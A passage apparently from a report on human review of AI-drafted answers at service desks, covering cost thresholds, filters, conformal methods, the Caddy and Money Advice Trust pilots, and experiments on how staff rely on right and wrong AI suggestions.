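Supervisors can also correct drafts, as well as approve or reject them. Suppose the supervisor catches every wrong draft and replaces it with a right answer, at an extra cost of 0.7. The staff member then always gets a right answer, and the value of p above which review is better than withholding falls from 0.5 to 0.29. A box for corrections could therefore make reviews much more valuable.

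### What a filter does to 1,000 drafts

A checker that compares drafts with their sources can also block the drafts it flags. Suppose 85% of the shop's drafts are right, and the checker blocks 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts written | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| Shown | 765 | 60 | 825 |

Staff see 825 drafts, of which 765 (92.7%) are right. The shop withholds the other 175, or 17.5% of all drafts, and almost half of those (85) are also right.

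On the shop's figures, the filter is worth using even though it blocks so many right drafts. Showing all 1,000 drafts would lose 500 units, or about 42 hours of work. With the filter, the shop gains 225 units, or about 19 hours. The benefit shrinks as the assistant improves, and once more than about 98% of drafts are right, this checker loses more time than it saves.

The shop could also send the blocked drafts to a supervisor. A supervisor who only approves or rejects them would barely break even, since slightly fewer than half are right. Having the supervisor also correct the wrong ones would probably be worth the time.

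If a supervisor caught every error, it would be worth sending them the drafts that passed as well, because 92.7% is below the 94.4% limit for showing without review. But people may also miss the errors that a checker misses, such as a draft that accurately repeats last year's audio policy. If the supervisor caught only 70% of these errors, the shop would do better to show the drafts straight away.

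### Coverage and error

A filter accepts or rejects each draft, while a confidence score lets the operator choose how strict to be by setting the minimum score a draft needs to be shown. Coverage is the share of drafts that staff see, and error is the share of those shown drafts that are wrong. Raising the minimum score usually lowers both coverage and error.

Suppose the shop has marked 1,000 drafts with well-calibrated scores. Of these, 400 have a score of 0.98, 300 have 0.90, 200 have 0.75 and 100 have 0.38.

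| Lowest score shown | Coverage | Wrong drafts shown | Error | Right drafts withheld | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 100% | 150 | 15.0% | 0 | −500 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 88 | 9.8% | 38 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 38 | 5.4% | 188 | 320 |
| 0.98 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 458 | 320 |

The last two thresholds have the same value because showing a draft with a 90% chance of being right breaks even at these costs. Staff would still notice a difference, since they would see a draft for 70% of questions under one threshold and only 40% under the other.

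Adding a supervisor who catches every error raises the best value from 320 to 490. To reach 490, the shop shows the 400 drafts with a score of 0.98, sends 500 for review and withholds the other 100. Reviewing all 1,000 would give a value of only 350, because the supervisor would also spend time on drafts that are nearly always right and drafts that are usually wrong.

These gains depend on how well the scores separate right drafts from wrong ones.

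An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions the assistant answers, because it can avoid mistakes by rarely answering. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how a British government team developed a chatbot that answers the public directly. The team's goals included answer rate, groundedness and factual accuracy, and each new version had to improve at least one without worsening any other.

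### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked on 1,000 past drafts might have done so partly by luck. Conformal methods, which statisticians have developed since the late 1990s, allow for this when setting the threshold. They work with any language model and any score, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose the shop wants no more than 5% of questions to put a wrong draft in front of staff. It takes n marked drafts and chooses the lowest threshold at which:

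(wrong drafts shown + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

The extra 1s count the next draft as wrong and shown, which is the worst case. With 1,000 marked drafts, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong ones. In the table, a threshold of 0.75 lets through 88 and a threshold of 0.90 lets through 38, so the shop picks 0.90. If the next draft comes from the same mix of questions as the marked drafts, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,001 drafts in the combined set. Its chance of being both wrong and shown is therefore at most 5%, averaged over the samples the shop might have drawn.

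This limit applies to the share of all questions that lead to a wrong draft on the screen, including questions whose drafts staff never see. At a threshold of 0.90, that share is 3.8%, but 5.4% of the drafts shown are wrong. A shop that wants to limit the error rate among the drafts shown can use an ordinary statistical bound. At a threshold of 0.98, 8 of 400 drafts were wrong, so the shop can be 95% confident that this error rate is below about 3.6%, provided it chose the threshold in advance. If it tries several thresholds and keeps the best, it needs a stricter test.

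The guarantee holds even when the score is a poor guide to which drafts are correct, but the method can then withhold so many drafts that the assistant is useless. In the shop's earlier sample of 100 drafts, 60 had the highest score, 95%, and 12 of those were wrong. Showing only those 60 would still let through too many errors, so the method would withhold every draft. It would also withhold every draft if it had fewer than 19 marked drafts to work from, even if all of them were correct.

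In their original form, conformal methods produce a set of possible answers instead of a threshold. They guarantee that the set includes the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time, a rate statisticians also call coverage. For the headphones, the set might contain both "yes" and "only if they are faulty", a clear sign that the draft needs review. But a set built from the model's own samples can't include the right answer if the model never writes it.

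The guarantee depends on three conditions that a service desk can easily break:

- **The new questions resemble the marked ones.** A new returns policy or a rush of questions after Christmas breaks this condition, just as it spoils a correction to confidence scores.
- **The marks are right.** If the people marking drafts rely on last year's policy, the method will limit disagreement with last year's policy.
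- **The sample represents all drafts.** Supervisors' decisions are a convenient source of marks, but if only doubtful drafts go to supervisors, the sample leaves out the drafts that staff see without a review.

Even when all three conditions hold, the limit applies to the average across topics, so a single topic can exceed it. The shop can set a separate threshold for each topic, but each topic needs its own marked drafts.

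### Caddy and its supervisors

Citizens Advice chose to have a person review every draft instead of setting a threshold. Its local charities in England and Wales advise people on matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, supervisors could not keep up with the questions, and clients waited longer. This account comes from Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which reports a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of the charity's group in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford.

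Pearson's group developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit. In *Building Caddy*, published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Pearson says the prototype took about four weeks and the current version about 12 months, at roughly two days a week. Caddy ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. It started at two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*, and later spread to six offices.

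The adviser types a question into the chat program they already use. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the government's website, and AdviserNet, the charity's knowledge base, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, can add comments, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. According to i.AI's guide, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it. Otherwise, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in their own words.

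### The trial behind the 80% figure

The best-known result is that 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to pass on without revision. i.AI's summary page, *Caddy*, attributes this figure to a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Neither i.AI nor Citizens Advice seems to have published a full report of the trial. In mid-2026, i.AI's list of publications, *Insights*, had evaluations of two other tools but only a blog post about Caddy.

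Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that i.AI compared these advisers with a control group. None of the public accounts states how many advisers took part, how large the control group was, or whether i.AI randomised advisers, calls or whole offices. The number of advisers matters because 1,000 calls handled by 20 advisers are much weaker evidence than 1,000 handled by 200.

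The figures for speed measure different things:

- **Time to answer the adviser's question.** Stanford Justice Innovation reports a fall from ten minutes to four. It calls this a 50% drop, though it is 60%.
- **Length of the phone call.** Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News report, gives a fall from eight minutes to four.
- **Time for Caddy and the supervisor together.** i.AI's summary gives about four minutes to generate, validate and return an answer, with no figure for comparison.

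If the model took only seconds to write a draft, as is typical, most of the four minutes went on waiting for the supervisor and on the review.

The other results are advisers' own reports. UKAuthority reports that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's issue. Later accounts leave out some of these qualifications. In its summary, i.AI says advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve issues, without mentioning that this was their own judgement. The UK government's July 2025 press release *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* describes them as "twice as confident in providing accurate answers". The public accounts don't give the percentages, so a doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40% of advisers who feel confident, or from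 45% to 90%.

Advisers knew whether they had Caddy, which could have affected their answers. More importantly, confidence is a good outcome only if the advice is right. None of these accounts includes checks on the advice clients received or on what happened to them afterwards.

### Who judged the drafts, and what was wrong with the rest

Supervisors judged the drafts as part of their normal work, knowing that Caddy had written them. The 80% is therefore the share of drafts they approved. Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as Caddy's accuracy, but the share of drafts that were correct could be higher or lower.

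Supervisors can approve the same share of drafts but let through very different numbers of wrong ones. If 75% of drafts are right and supervisors approve all of those and a fifth of the wrong ones, they approve 80% in total, and one approved draft in 16 is wrong. If 88% are right, but supervisors reject a tenth of those over wording or missing detail and approve one in 15 of the wrong ones, they still approve 80%, but about one approved draft in 100 is wrong. To tell these cases apart, someone has to independently check a sample of approved and rejected drafts.

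Pearson's team found that drafts failed mainly because Caddy searched only two websites, which didn't always cover specialised welfare and debt cases, and because some of the advisers' questions were vague or incomplete. The team planned to add sources, train advisers to write better questions and have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

No published figures show how many drafts failed for each reason, or how many would have harmed a client. A draft that omits a useful link and one that gives the wrong appeal deadline both count as failures, but only the second has a large L. Without that breakdown, another organisation can't use the 80% to decide how much review it needs.

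### Whether universal review was later relaxed

In March 2025, one of the project's ethical principles was that a supervisor should review every answer, but Pearson was already discussing exceptions. Some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team was exploring this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a review.

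i.AI now seems to have relaxed the rule. Its page *Building better frontline services*, as it stood in September 2026, describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed". The page doesn't explain who or what decides this, how many answers skip the check or how accurate those answers are. More than 40 offices use Caddy, and over 70 more are waiting for it. The page also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like the tool, not how often it is right.

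The same Citizens Advice group has gone further with Sparky, an energy chatbot that answers clients directly. Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) calls Sparky's system "human-in-the-loop" because it passes complex queries from vulnerable people to an adviser. For Caddy, the same phrase meant that a supervisor read every answer. The group and the national charity have also discussed a version of Caddy for clients.

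A bank of vetted answers could save supervisors a lot of time, but the organisation needs to decide how many approvals are enough. If supervisors have checked an answer n times and found no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. The headphones shop can show a draft without review when its chance of error is below 5.6%, so it needs about 53 checks without an error. In the debt example, where L is 99, the limit is about 0.5%, so the organisation needs nearly 600. These figures assume that supervisors catch every error and that the rules don't change.

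A vetted answer also has to fit the new customer's situation. "Yes, within 30 days" might pass 53 checks for unopened goods and still be wrong for a customer who has opened her headphones. An organisation could reduce this risk by storing each answer with the conditions for using it, and removing the answer when the policy changes.

### Money Advice Trust's letters

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity that runs National Debtline, had advisers check AI-written letters confirming the advice they had given clients. The AI system writes each letter after the call, using the transcript and the client's record. The charity's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) gives results from two pilots, each with 20 advisers. Deciding whether to send, edit or reject a letter is similar to deciding what to do with a suggested answer to a customer's question.

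| Advisers' judgement | Pilot 1 (191 letters) | Pilot 2 (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter reports the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Something is missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| The letter includes something it shouldn't | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Some wording may be inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any of the four questions | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Advisers also rated the letters by colour. They marked 48.1% green (fit to send unchanged), 44.6% amber (needing less than two to three minutes of editing) and 7.3% red (unsuitable even after a quick edit).

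*Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) gives the charity's slightly different headline figures, with over 45% of letters ready to send and a further 47% needing only minor edits. These figures seem to combine two measures, the 46.2% of letters with no problem on any question and the other 46.5% that advisers didn't rate red.

"Minor edits" means edits that take little time, however serious the mistake. Advisers found that 18.9% of the letters in the second pilot misreported their advice, but rated only 7.3% red. If both figures cover the same letters, at least 11.6% misreported the advice but were still rated usable with no more than a quick edit. An adviser can change "stop paying" to "keep paying" in a few seconds, but only after noticing the mistake.

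The system improved between the pilots mainly by adding fewer things that didn't belong, but the share of letters with something missing stayed at 13.2%. Automatic checkers similarly tend to miss omitted conditions.

About 80% of Caddy's drafts needed no revision, compared with fewer than half of the letters. The letters' headline result, that more than 90% were usable with a little work, is similar to Caddy's only because it counts letters that needed minor edits as successes. The comparison is rough because a letter covers a whole call and can go wrong in more places than a short answer.

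The letters are also easier to review. The adviser was on the call and knows what they recommended, while Caddy's supervisor has to know the rule and learns about the case only from the adviser's question. No client is waiting on the line for the letter. Joseph concludes that people must always review the output, while the charity's report leaves open how much human oversight the live system will have and how good is "good enough". The charity could use the cost rule to work out how good the letters need to be, once it has estimated how much a wrong letter harms a client in debt.

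### Delay and supervisors' time

Supervisor review is most justified when mistakes cause large losses and staff have little experience. Pearson called Caddy's supervisors a crucial safeguard against AI errors. They also help the charity meet the rules for immigration advice, because a supervisor working under the charity's accreditation validates each answer. An organisation that could lose its accreditation should include that risk in L.

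At Citizens Advice, a review also replaced work that supervisors were already doing. Trainees would have asked supervisors anyway, and reading a draft is usually quicker than researching an answer. If staff at the headphones shop normally answer on their own, each review adds work, so the time saved at Citizens Advice is a poor guide to what the shop would save.

Delay can grow quickly as supervisors get busier. A supervisor who takes two and a half minutes per draft can review 24 an hour. If drafts arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from sending a draft to getting it back:

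minutes = 60 ÷ (24 − drafts per hour)

Staff wait 4.3 minutes on average when 10 drafts an hour go to review, and 15 minutes when 20 do. Sending only half the drafts for review, as the shop did with its three-way rule, could therefore shorten the wait enough to keep a customer who would otherwise leave.

c also includes the wait if the staff member can't do anything else while waiting. Review is never the best choice once c exceeds GL ÷ (G + L), which is 0.9 for the shop, or four and a half minutes. The supervisor takes two and a half minutes, so just over two minutes of idle time for the staff member would push c past that limit. This is less of a problem with email, because staff can work on other messages while they wait.

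As the assistant improves, supervisors spend more time finding each error. If 80% of drafts are right and the supervisor catches every error, finding one takes five reviews on average, or 12.5 minutes. If 98% are right, it takes 50 reviews, or more than two hours. A supervisor who has just read 49 good drafts in a row is also more likely to miss the bad one.

Organisations can instead give the drafts straight to experts. In the Department for Education's experiment, the assistant drafted answers for the central team's experts, who replied to the regional staff. The experts could add local knowledge that the guidance lacked, and nobody had to wait for a separate approval. The consultancy dxw stresses that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers, which limits this approach to organisations with enough experts. dxw doesn't report how accurate the drafts were.

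### Supervisors who defer to the draft

A supervisor may approve a draft because it reads well and has a link, without working out the answer themselves. Experiments have found this kind of overreliance among people who use AI suggestions, and seniority doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will avoid it. If a draft is based on last year's audio policy, opening the cited page won't show that the draft is out of date, so the supervisor has to remember that the policy changed.

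Approval rates alone aren't enough to tell how often this happens. i.AI's tool Consult sorts public responses to government consultations into themes. In one evaluation listed in *Insights*, 125 reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses and took only 19 seconds per response. Consult may have been right most of the time, or the reviewers may often have deferred to it. Caddy's 80% is ambiguous in the same way.

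A UK government evaluation of a tool for analysing consultation responses used two designs that could help detect when reviewers defer to AI suggestions. In one, the researchers compared the tool's output with analysis by people who hadn't seen it. In the other, reviewers saw the output and could change it. If people agree with a tool much more often when they can see its output, some of that agreement is probably deference, though a good suggestion can also help a reviewer notice something they would have missed.

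The headphones shop could do the same with 50 questions. One supervisor answers them without seeing the drafts, another reviews the drafts as usual, and a third person who knows the policy settles the differences. At ten minutes a question, the first supervisor would need a little over a working day.

A more direct way to measure r is to put drafts with known errors into the review queue, using software that stops them from going any further. The shop could include one that allows the return of opened headphones and one that follows last year's policy. If the supervisor catches 14 of 20, r is about 70%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That range includes 56%, the point below which review is never worthwhile for the shop. If the supervisor catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–78%, and the shop can be fairly sure that review is worth the wait.

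## What staff do with right and wrong suggestions

If no supervisor reviews a draft, the staff member who receives it is the last person who can stop an error. Researchers call following a wrong suggestion overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. A company that guards only against overreliance can lose much of the benefit of a good assistant because staff reject its correct suggestions.

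The most useful evidence on how staff respond to right and wrong suggestions comes from people who help low-income households apply for food benefits. Like customer-service staff, they answer questions about complicated rules, and the right answer often depends on a detail of the case.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. The caseworkers advise clients on SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, but don't decide who receives it. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to see only the questions and 94 to also see a chatbot's suggestion beside each one.

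The researchers simulated the chatbot using answers they had collected in advance from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Benefits experts helped them pick the most helpful right answers and the most plausible wrong ones. The researchers mixed these into ten chatbots, ranging from one that was wrong on 21 of the 45 questions (53% accurate) to one that was always right. The results therefore don't depend on how good the two models were, which matters because both are now old.

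| Simulated chatbot | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 76.3% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, from 49% unaided. The unaided score is low because the researchers based the questions on mistakes that government benefit offices often make. Guessing would give a score of 20–25%. Caseworkers thought about half of the questions resembled their daily work, so staff who mostly handle routine questions would probably start with a higher score and gain less.

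Caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions (a median of 37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds). Conversations at Comcast got shorter, but the tool there replaced a search, whereas these caseworkers had nothing to search.

### The same questions with right and wrong suggestions

Some questions never came with a wrong suggestion, often because the models hadn't produced one. For a fair comparison, Gosciak and colleagues used only the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the unaided group did on it.

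| Questions | Number | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Overall, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 19.5 points. (The paper's text gives 18, but its chart and regression table both give 19.5.) On easy questions, it lowered accuracy by 45 points, which means many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

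Wrong suggestions were especially misleading when the answer depended on the client. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Older clients and those on disability benefits can, but a younger client without a disability can't. On four such questions, 33% of answers were right without a suggestion, but only 7% were right after a wrong one. Four questions are too few for a precise figure, but the headphones draft contains the same kind of error.

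Caseworkers had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. When asked afterwards, they estimated on average that 76% of its suggestions had been right, and the correlation between their estimates and the true figures was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study's design partly explains this, because more than half of them had chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, which left little variation to detect. But others had chatbots that were wrong on at least a third of the questions, so the design doesn't fully explain the weak correlation.

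Years of experience made little difference to scores. How often a caseworker had followed earlier suggestions was a better guide to whether they would follow the next one. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that people mostly acted on a general tendency to agree and were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

### How accurate an assistant has to be

These figures make it possible to work out when suggestions do more good than harm. Let C be staff accuracy with no suggestion, R their accuracy with a right one and W their accuracy with a wrong one. If a share x of the suggestions is right, staff accuracy with the assistant is:

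xR + (1 − x)W

This is higher than C when:

x > (C − W) ÷ (R − W)

For all 35 questions, the break-even point is (38.0 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. For the easy questions, it is (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%.

| Questions | Gain from a right suggestion | Loss from a wrong one | Suggestions help if right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10.4 points | 45.3 points | 81% |
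| Medium | 25.2 points | 31.7 points | 56% |
| Hard | 45.3 points | 9.2 points | 17% |
| All | 34.9 points | 19.5 points | 36% |

This is the rule for showing a draft, L ÷ (L + G), with gains and losses measured in right answers instead of minutes. It counts every right answer equally, so a desk where some mistakes are very serious needs a higher figure.

The study grew out of a real chatbot that a company called Nava built for caseworkers. The chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a gain of 37 points on hard questions and 2 on easy ones. When the researchers asked the questions without answer options, as a caseworker would, the chatbot got 76% right. With a chatbot that accurate, caseworkers would do about 3 points worse on easy questions than with no chatbot.

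In practice the harm should be smaller, because a chatbot is usually more accurate on easy questions than it is on average. Only four of the roughly 30 easy questions in the study ever came with a wrong suggestion, compared with 20 of the 30 hard ones. For the headphones shop, the harm depends on how often the assistant is right on questions its staff could answer from memory.

The 81% break-even point is uncertain, partly because it rests on only four questions. The effect of a right suggestion, estimated at a 10-point gain, could plausibly be anything from a 2-point loss to a 23-point gain. If a wrong suggestion still causes a 45-point loss, a 23-point gain would lower the break-even point to about 66%, while with no gain, no assistant could reach it.

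The labels also exaggerate the contrast between easy and hard. The researchers sorted the questions by the unaided group's results, sometimes with as few as eight people answering a question, so some questions counted as easy because those people happened to know the answer. This raises C for the easy questions, which makes wrong suggestions look more harmful and right ones less useful. Three questions avoid the problem because the researchers chose them in advance and put them in every test. On those, accuracy was 58.1% with no suggestion, 81.7% with a right one and 24.7% with a wrong one, which gives a break-even point of 59%.

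The 36% is probably too low for the test as a whole, because 20 of the 35 questions were hard. Gosciak and colleagues fitted a straight line to caseworkers' scores on all 45 questions, and it crosses the unaided score at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%. This is a short extrapolation, since 48% is slightly below the accuracy of the worst chatbot they tested.

The calculation also assumes that a suggestion has the same effect whether it comes from a good assistant or a bad one. If staff learned to distrust a bad assistant, its wrong suggestions would do less harm, but its right ones would also help less. The experiment gives this assumption some support. When the researchers accounted for difficulty and for whether each suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy made almost no difference to the answers, although the data can't rule out an effect of several points. Caseworkers followed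 the worst chatbots a little less often, but this could be due to chance.

Half an hour with a new tool is a weak test of the assumption, though. Service staff use the same assistant for months and hear back from customers when an answer was wrong. They can also open the policy page, which the caseworkers couldn't, and most of the errors they meet won't have been picked by experts for being plausible. Wrong suggestions should therefore do less harm in everyday work. But staff with a queue of customers may check less carefully than people taking a test.

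### Right suggestions that staff reject

Caseworkers with the best chatbots saw right suggestions for about 44 of 45 questions but answered only 34 correctly, so they rejected roughly ten right suggestions. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" because caseworkers' scores barely rose once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate. A steady habit of rejecting some suggestions could produce this pattern, even if caseworkers don't change their behaviour when a chatbot gets very good. Across the whole test, caseworkers who saw a right suggestion chose the right answer 79% of the time. If that rate doesn't change, they can score at most 79%, even with a perfect chatbot. On the researchers' fitted line, caseworkers score about 52% with the worst chatbot and 78% with the perfect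 one, while the chatbots' own accuracy rises from 53% to 100%, so the gap between caseworker and chatbot grows from 1 point to 22.

A caseworker who copied every suggestion from an 85% accurate chatbot would have scored 85%, while the fitted line gives 70% for those who used their judgement. Having a person review suggestions can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it, and a company can find out which is happening only by measuring staff and chatbot together. The result doesn't mean staff should copy everything, because these questions were hard and the caseworkers had no way to check a suggestion.

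At that accuracy, underreliance is also the more frequent failure. In 1,000 questions like the 35 in the comparison, with 850 right suggestions and 150 wrong ones, caseworkers would give a wrong answer despite a right suggestion about 230 times. Wrong suggestions would turn about 29 right answers into wrong ones. Those 29 errors are worse, however, because the assistant caused them. When a caseworker rejects a right suggestion, the client usually gets the same answer they would have got without the assistant.

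Gosciak and colleagues think caseworkers rejected right suggestions because they didn't trust the chatbot. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Some of the wrong answers may be due to inattention, since 37% of participants failed a question in the middle of the test that checked whether they were reading the instructions. However, excluding them hardly changes the results, and the participants who passed scored 76.6% with the best chatbots.

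### Whether better suggestions make people careless

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI system can lead to worse decisions because the people using it stop paying attention.

The argument starts from a simple model in which checking a draft always reveals the right answer and takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer. A sensible staff member then checks any draft with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If every draft is 80% likely to be right, staff check them all, and no errors get through. If the company improves the assistant so that every draft is 95% likely to be right, staff check none, which saves effort but gives 5% of customers a wrong answer.

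To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate was good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters got no recommendations. The others got recommendations that were about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% accurate, and their instructions gave the accuracy. After each of the first 12 decisions, recruiters learned whether they were right. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

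| Accuracy of recommendations | How often recruiters followed them | Right decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The evidence for carelessness is weaker than the title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time than those with the 75% one, but about as much as those with no system. The weaker system made people work harder, but there is no clear sign that the better ones made them work less. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application also did not differ significantly between the groups.

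The 1-point difference in right decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point scale that gave credit for being confident when right. On that scale, the group with the 75% system did better, 7.4 to 7.2, but the result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The almost perfect system produced by far the best decisions on both measures. These results are a poor reason for a service desk to choose a less accurate assistant, although Dell'Acqua suggests that lower quality may sometimes be best.

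Both experiments found underreliance. Recruiters who were told the system was right more than 99% of the time still overruled it in about 15% of cases, and were almost always wrong to do so. Recruiters using the 85% system would have raised their share of right decisions by 11 percentage points if they had followed every recommendation.

The studies differ on how much a more accurate system helps. On the line fitted to the caseworkers' results, a ten-point increase in chatbot accuracy adds five to six points to the human score. The recruiters gained nothing from the same improvement, and the reported p-value is hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about two points.

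The most likely explanation is that recruiters knew how accurate their system was and caseworkers didn't. Recruiters followed the 75% accurate system about half the time and the 85% accurate one about three-quarters of the time, so they could relax when they expected fewer errors. Caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often and spent as long on each question as people with no suggestions. The break-even calculation could therefore fail when people know an assistant's accuracy, because knowing it changes how they treat the suggestions.

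Extra effort could also help recruiters more than caseworkers. A recruiter who spent ten more seconds could open another part of the application and find something the system had missed, while a caseworker who didn't know the rule could think for longer and still not know it. Service desk staff are somewhere in between, because they can open the returns policy and find a missing condition, but only if they suspect that the draft has left something out.

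### Errors that staff notice and correct

Some errors are obvious to the person using the tool, and these mostly just take time to fix. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a call centre of Guangxi Power Grid, a Chinese electricity company, and interviewed 13 of its staff. Qin and two co-authors work for the company.

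The call centre's assistant transcribes calls as they happen, fills in forms and drafts a description of the customer's problem. Staff liked the transcript because it saved them from memorising addresses and ID numbers. When one employee's headset stopped working during a call, he carried on by reading the customer's words on the screen.

Staff also had a lot to correct. The assistant broke phone numbers into pieces, so staff retyped them. It handled strong accents and Cantonese poorly, and on calls of more than half an hour it sometimes stopped transcribing after 10 or 15 minutes. When it filled in an address, it also chose the power supply unit for the job, so a mistake in one field could send the work to the wrong team. A team leader warned that accepting its entries without checking would lead to "many errors". The team leader also found its draft descriptions so wordy that trimming one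 could take longer than writing it from scratch.

Most of these errors were in transcripts and forms, where they are easier to spot than in answers. A staff member who has just heard a phone number can see that the screen shows a different one, but a caseworker who reads a wrong suggestion about medical expenses has nothing to compare it with unless they already know the rule. The staff at Guangxi may therefore be good at catching the errors they described and still miss a wrong statement about tariffs.

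The assistant also flagged customers who sounded upset. One staff member said it just reacted to volume and often mistook a normal voice for a bad mood. Most staff ignored the flags because they could hear the customer themselves. Staff could also come to ignore a checker that marks doubtful claims in suggested answers if most of its warnings are false alarms. Qin and colleagues interviewed staff but didn't analyse usage logs, so their study can't show how often staff ignored a correct flag or how many errors they missed.

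### Helping staff tell right from wrong

A link to the source is the best-supported remedy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers wrote Theta's responses beforehand and varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Each participant saw all the combinations.

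Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Explanations made people even more likely to follow right answers, but also more likely to follow wrong ones. Each made participants more confident in their final answer and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Service desks therefore have reason to show the policy beside the draft and to be wary of persuasive reasoning. "Yes, because our policy gives you 30 days" may be more convincing than a plain "yes" without being more accurate.

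The participants in this experiment were not answering customers. Sources also help only people who look at them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked on the links. A source can also confirm a mistake, as last year's audio policy would for the headphones draft. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study saw no citations, and the researchers are now testing whether quoting the policy improves accuracy.

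People were less likely to follow a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This finding rests on only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and the contradictions had arisen naturally, so other features of those three may have contributed. A service desk could still use the idea by displaying the whole rule, word for word, directly under the draft. Staff could then see, without clicking on anything, that a "yes" in the draft contradicts "only if they are faulty" in the rule.

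**Highlighted words and hedged phrasing.** Some tools highlight the parts of an answer the model was least sure of, or add phrases such as "I'm not certain". Kim and colleagues summarise several recent studies and report that some of these cues help people rely on the right answers and others don't. A company would have to test its own version, and the test should include right drafts as well as wrong ones, because a highlight that makes staff suspicious of everything would add to underreliance.

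Showing a confidence score beside each draft could in principle reduce both failures. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which such scores improved trust but not accuracy when people and the AI system tended to make the same mistakes. Their own figures show why this could happen. Suppose a perfect score led caseworkers to ignore every wrong suggestion and answer as if they had seen none. Their accuracy in those cases would rise from 30% to 75% on easy questions but only from 13% to 22% on hard ones, because most people who reject the wrong answer to a hard question don't know the right one. A low score is much more useful if it comes with the policy page or the name of a colleague to ask.

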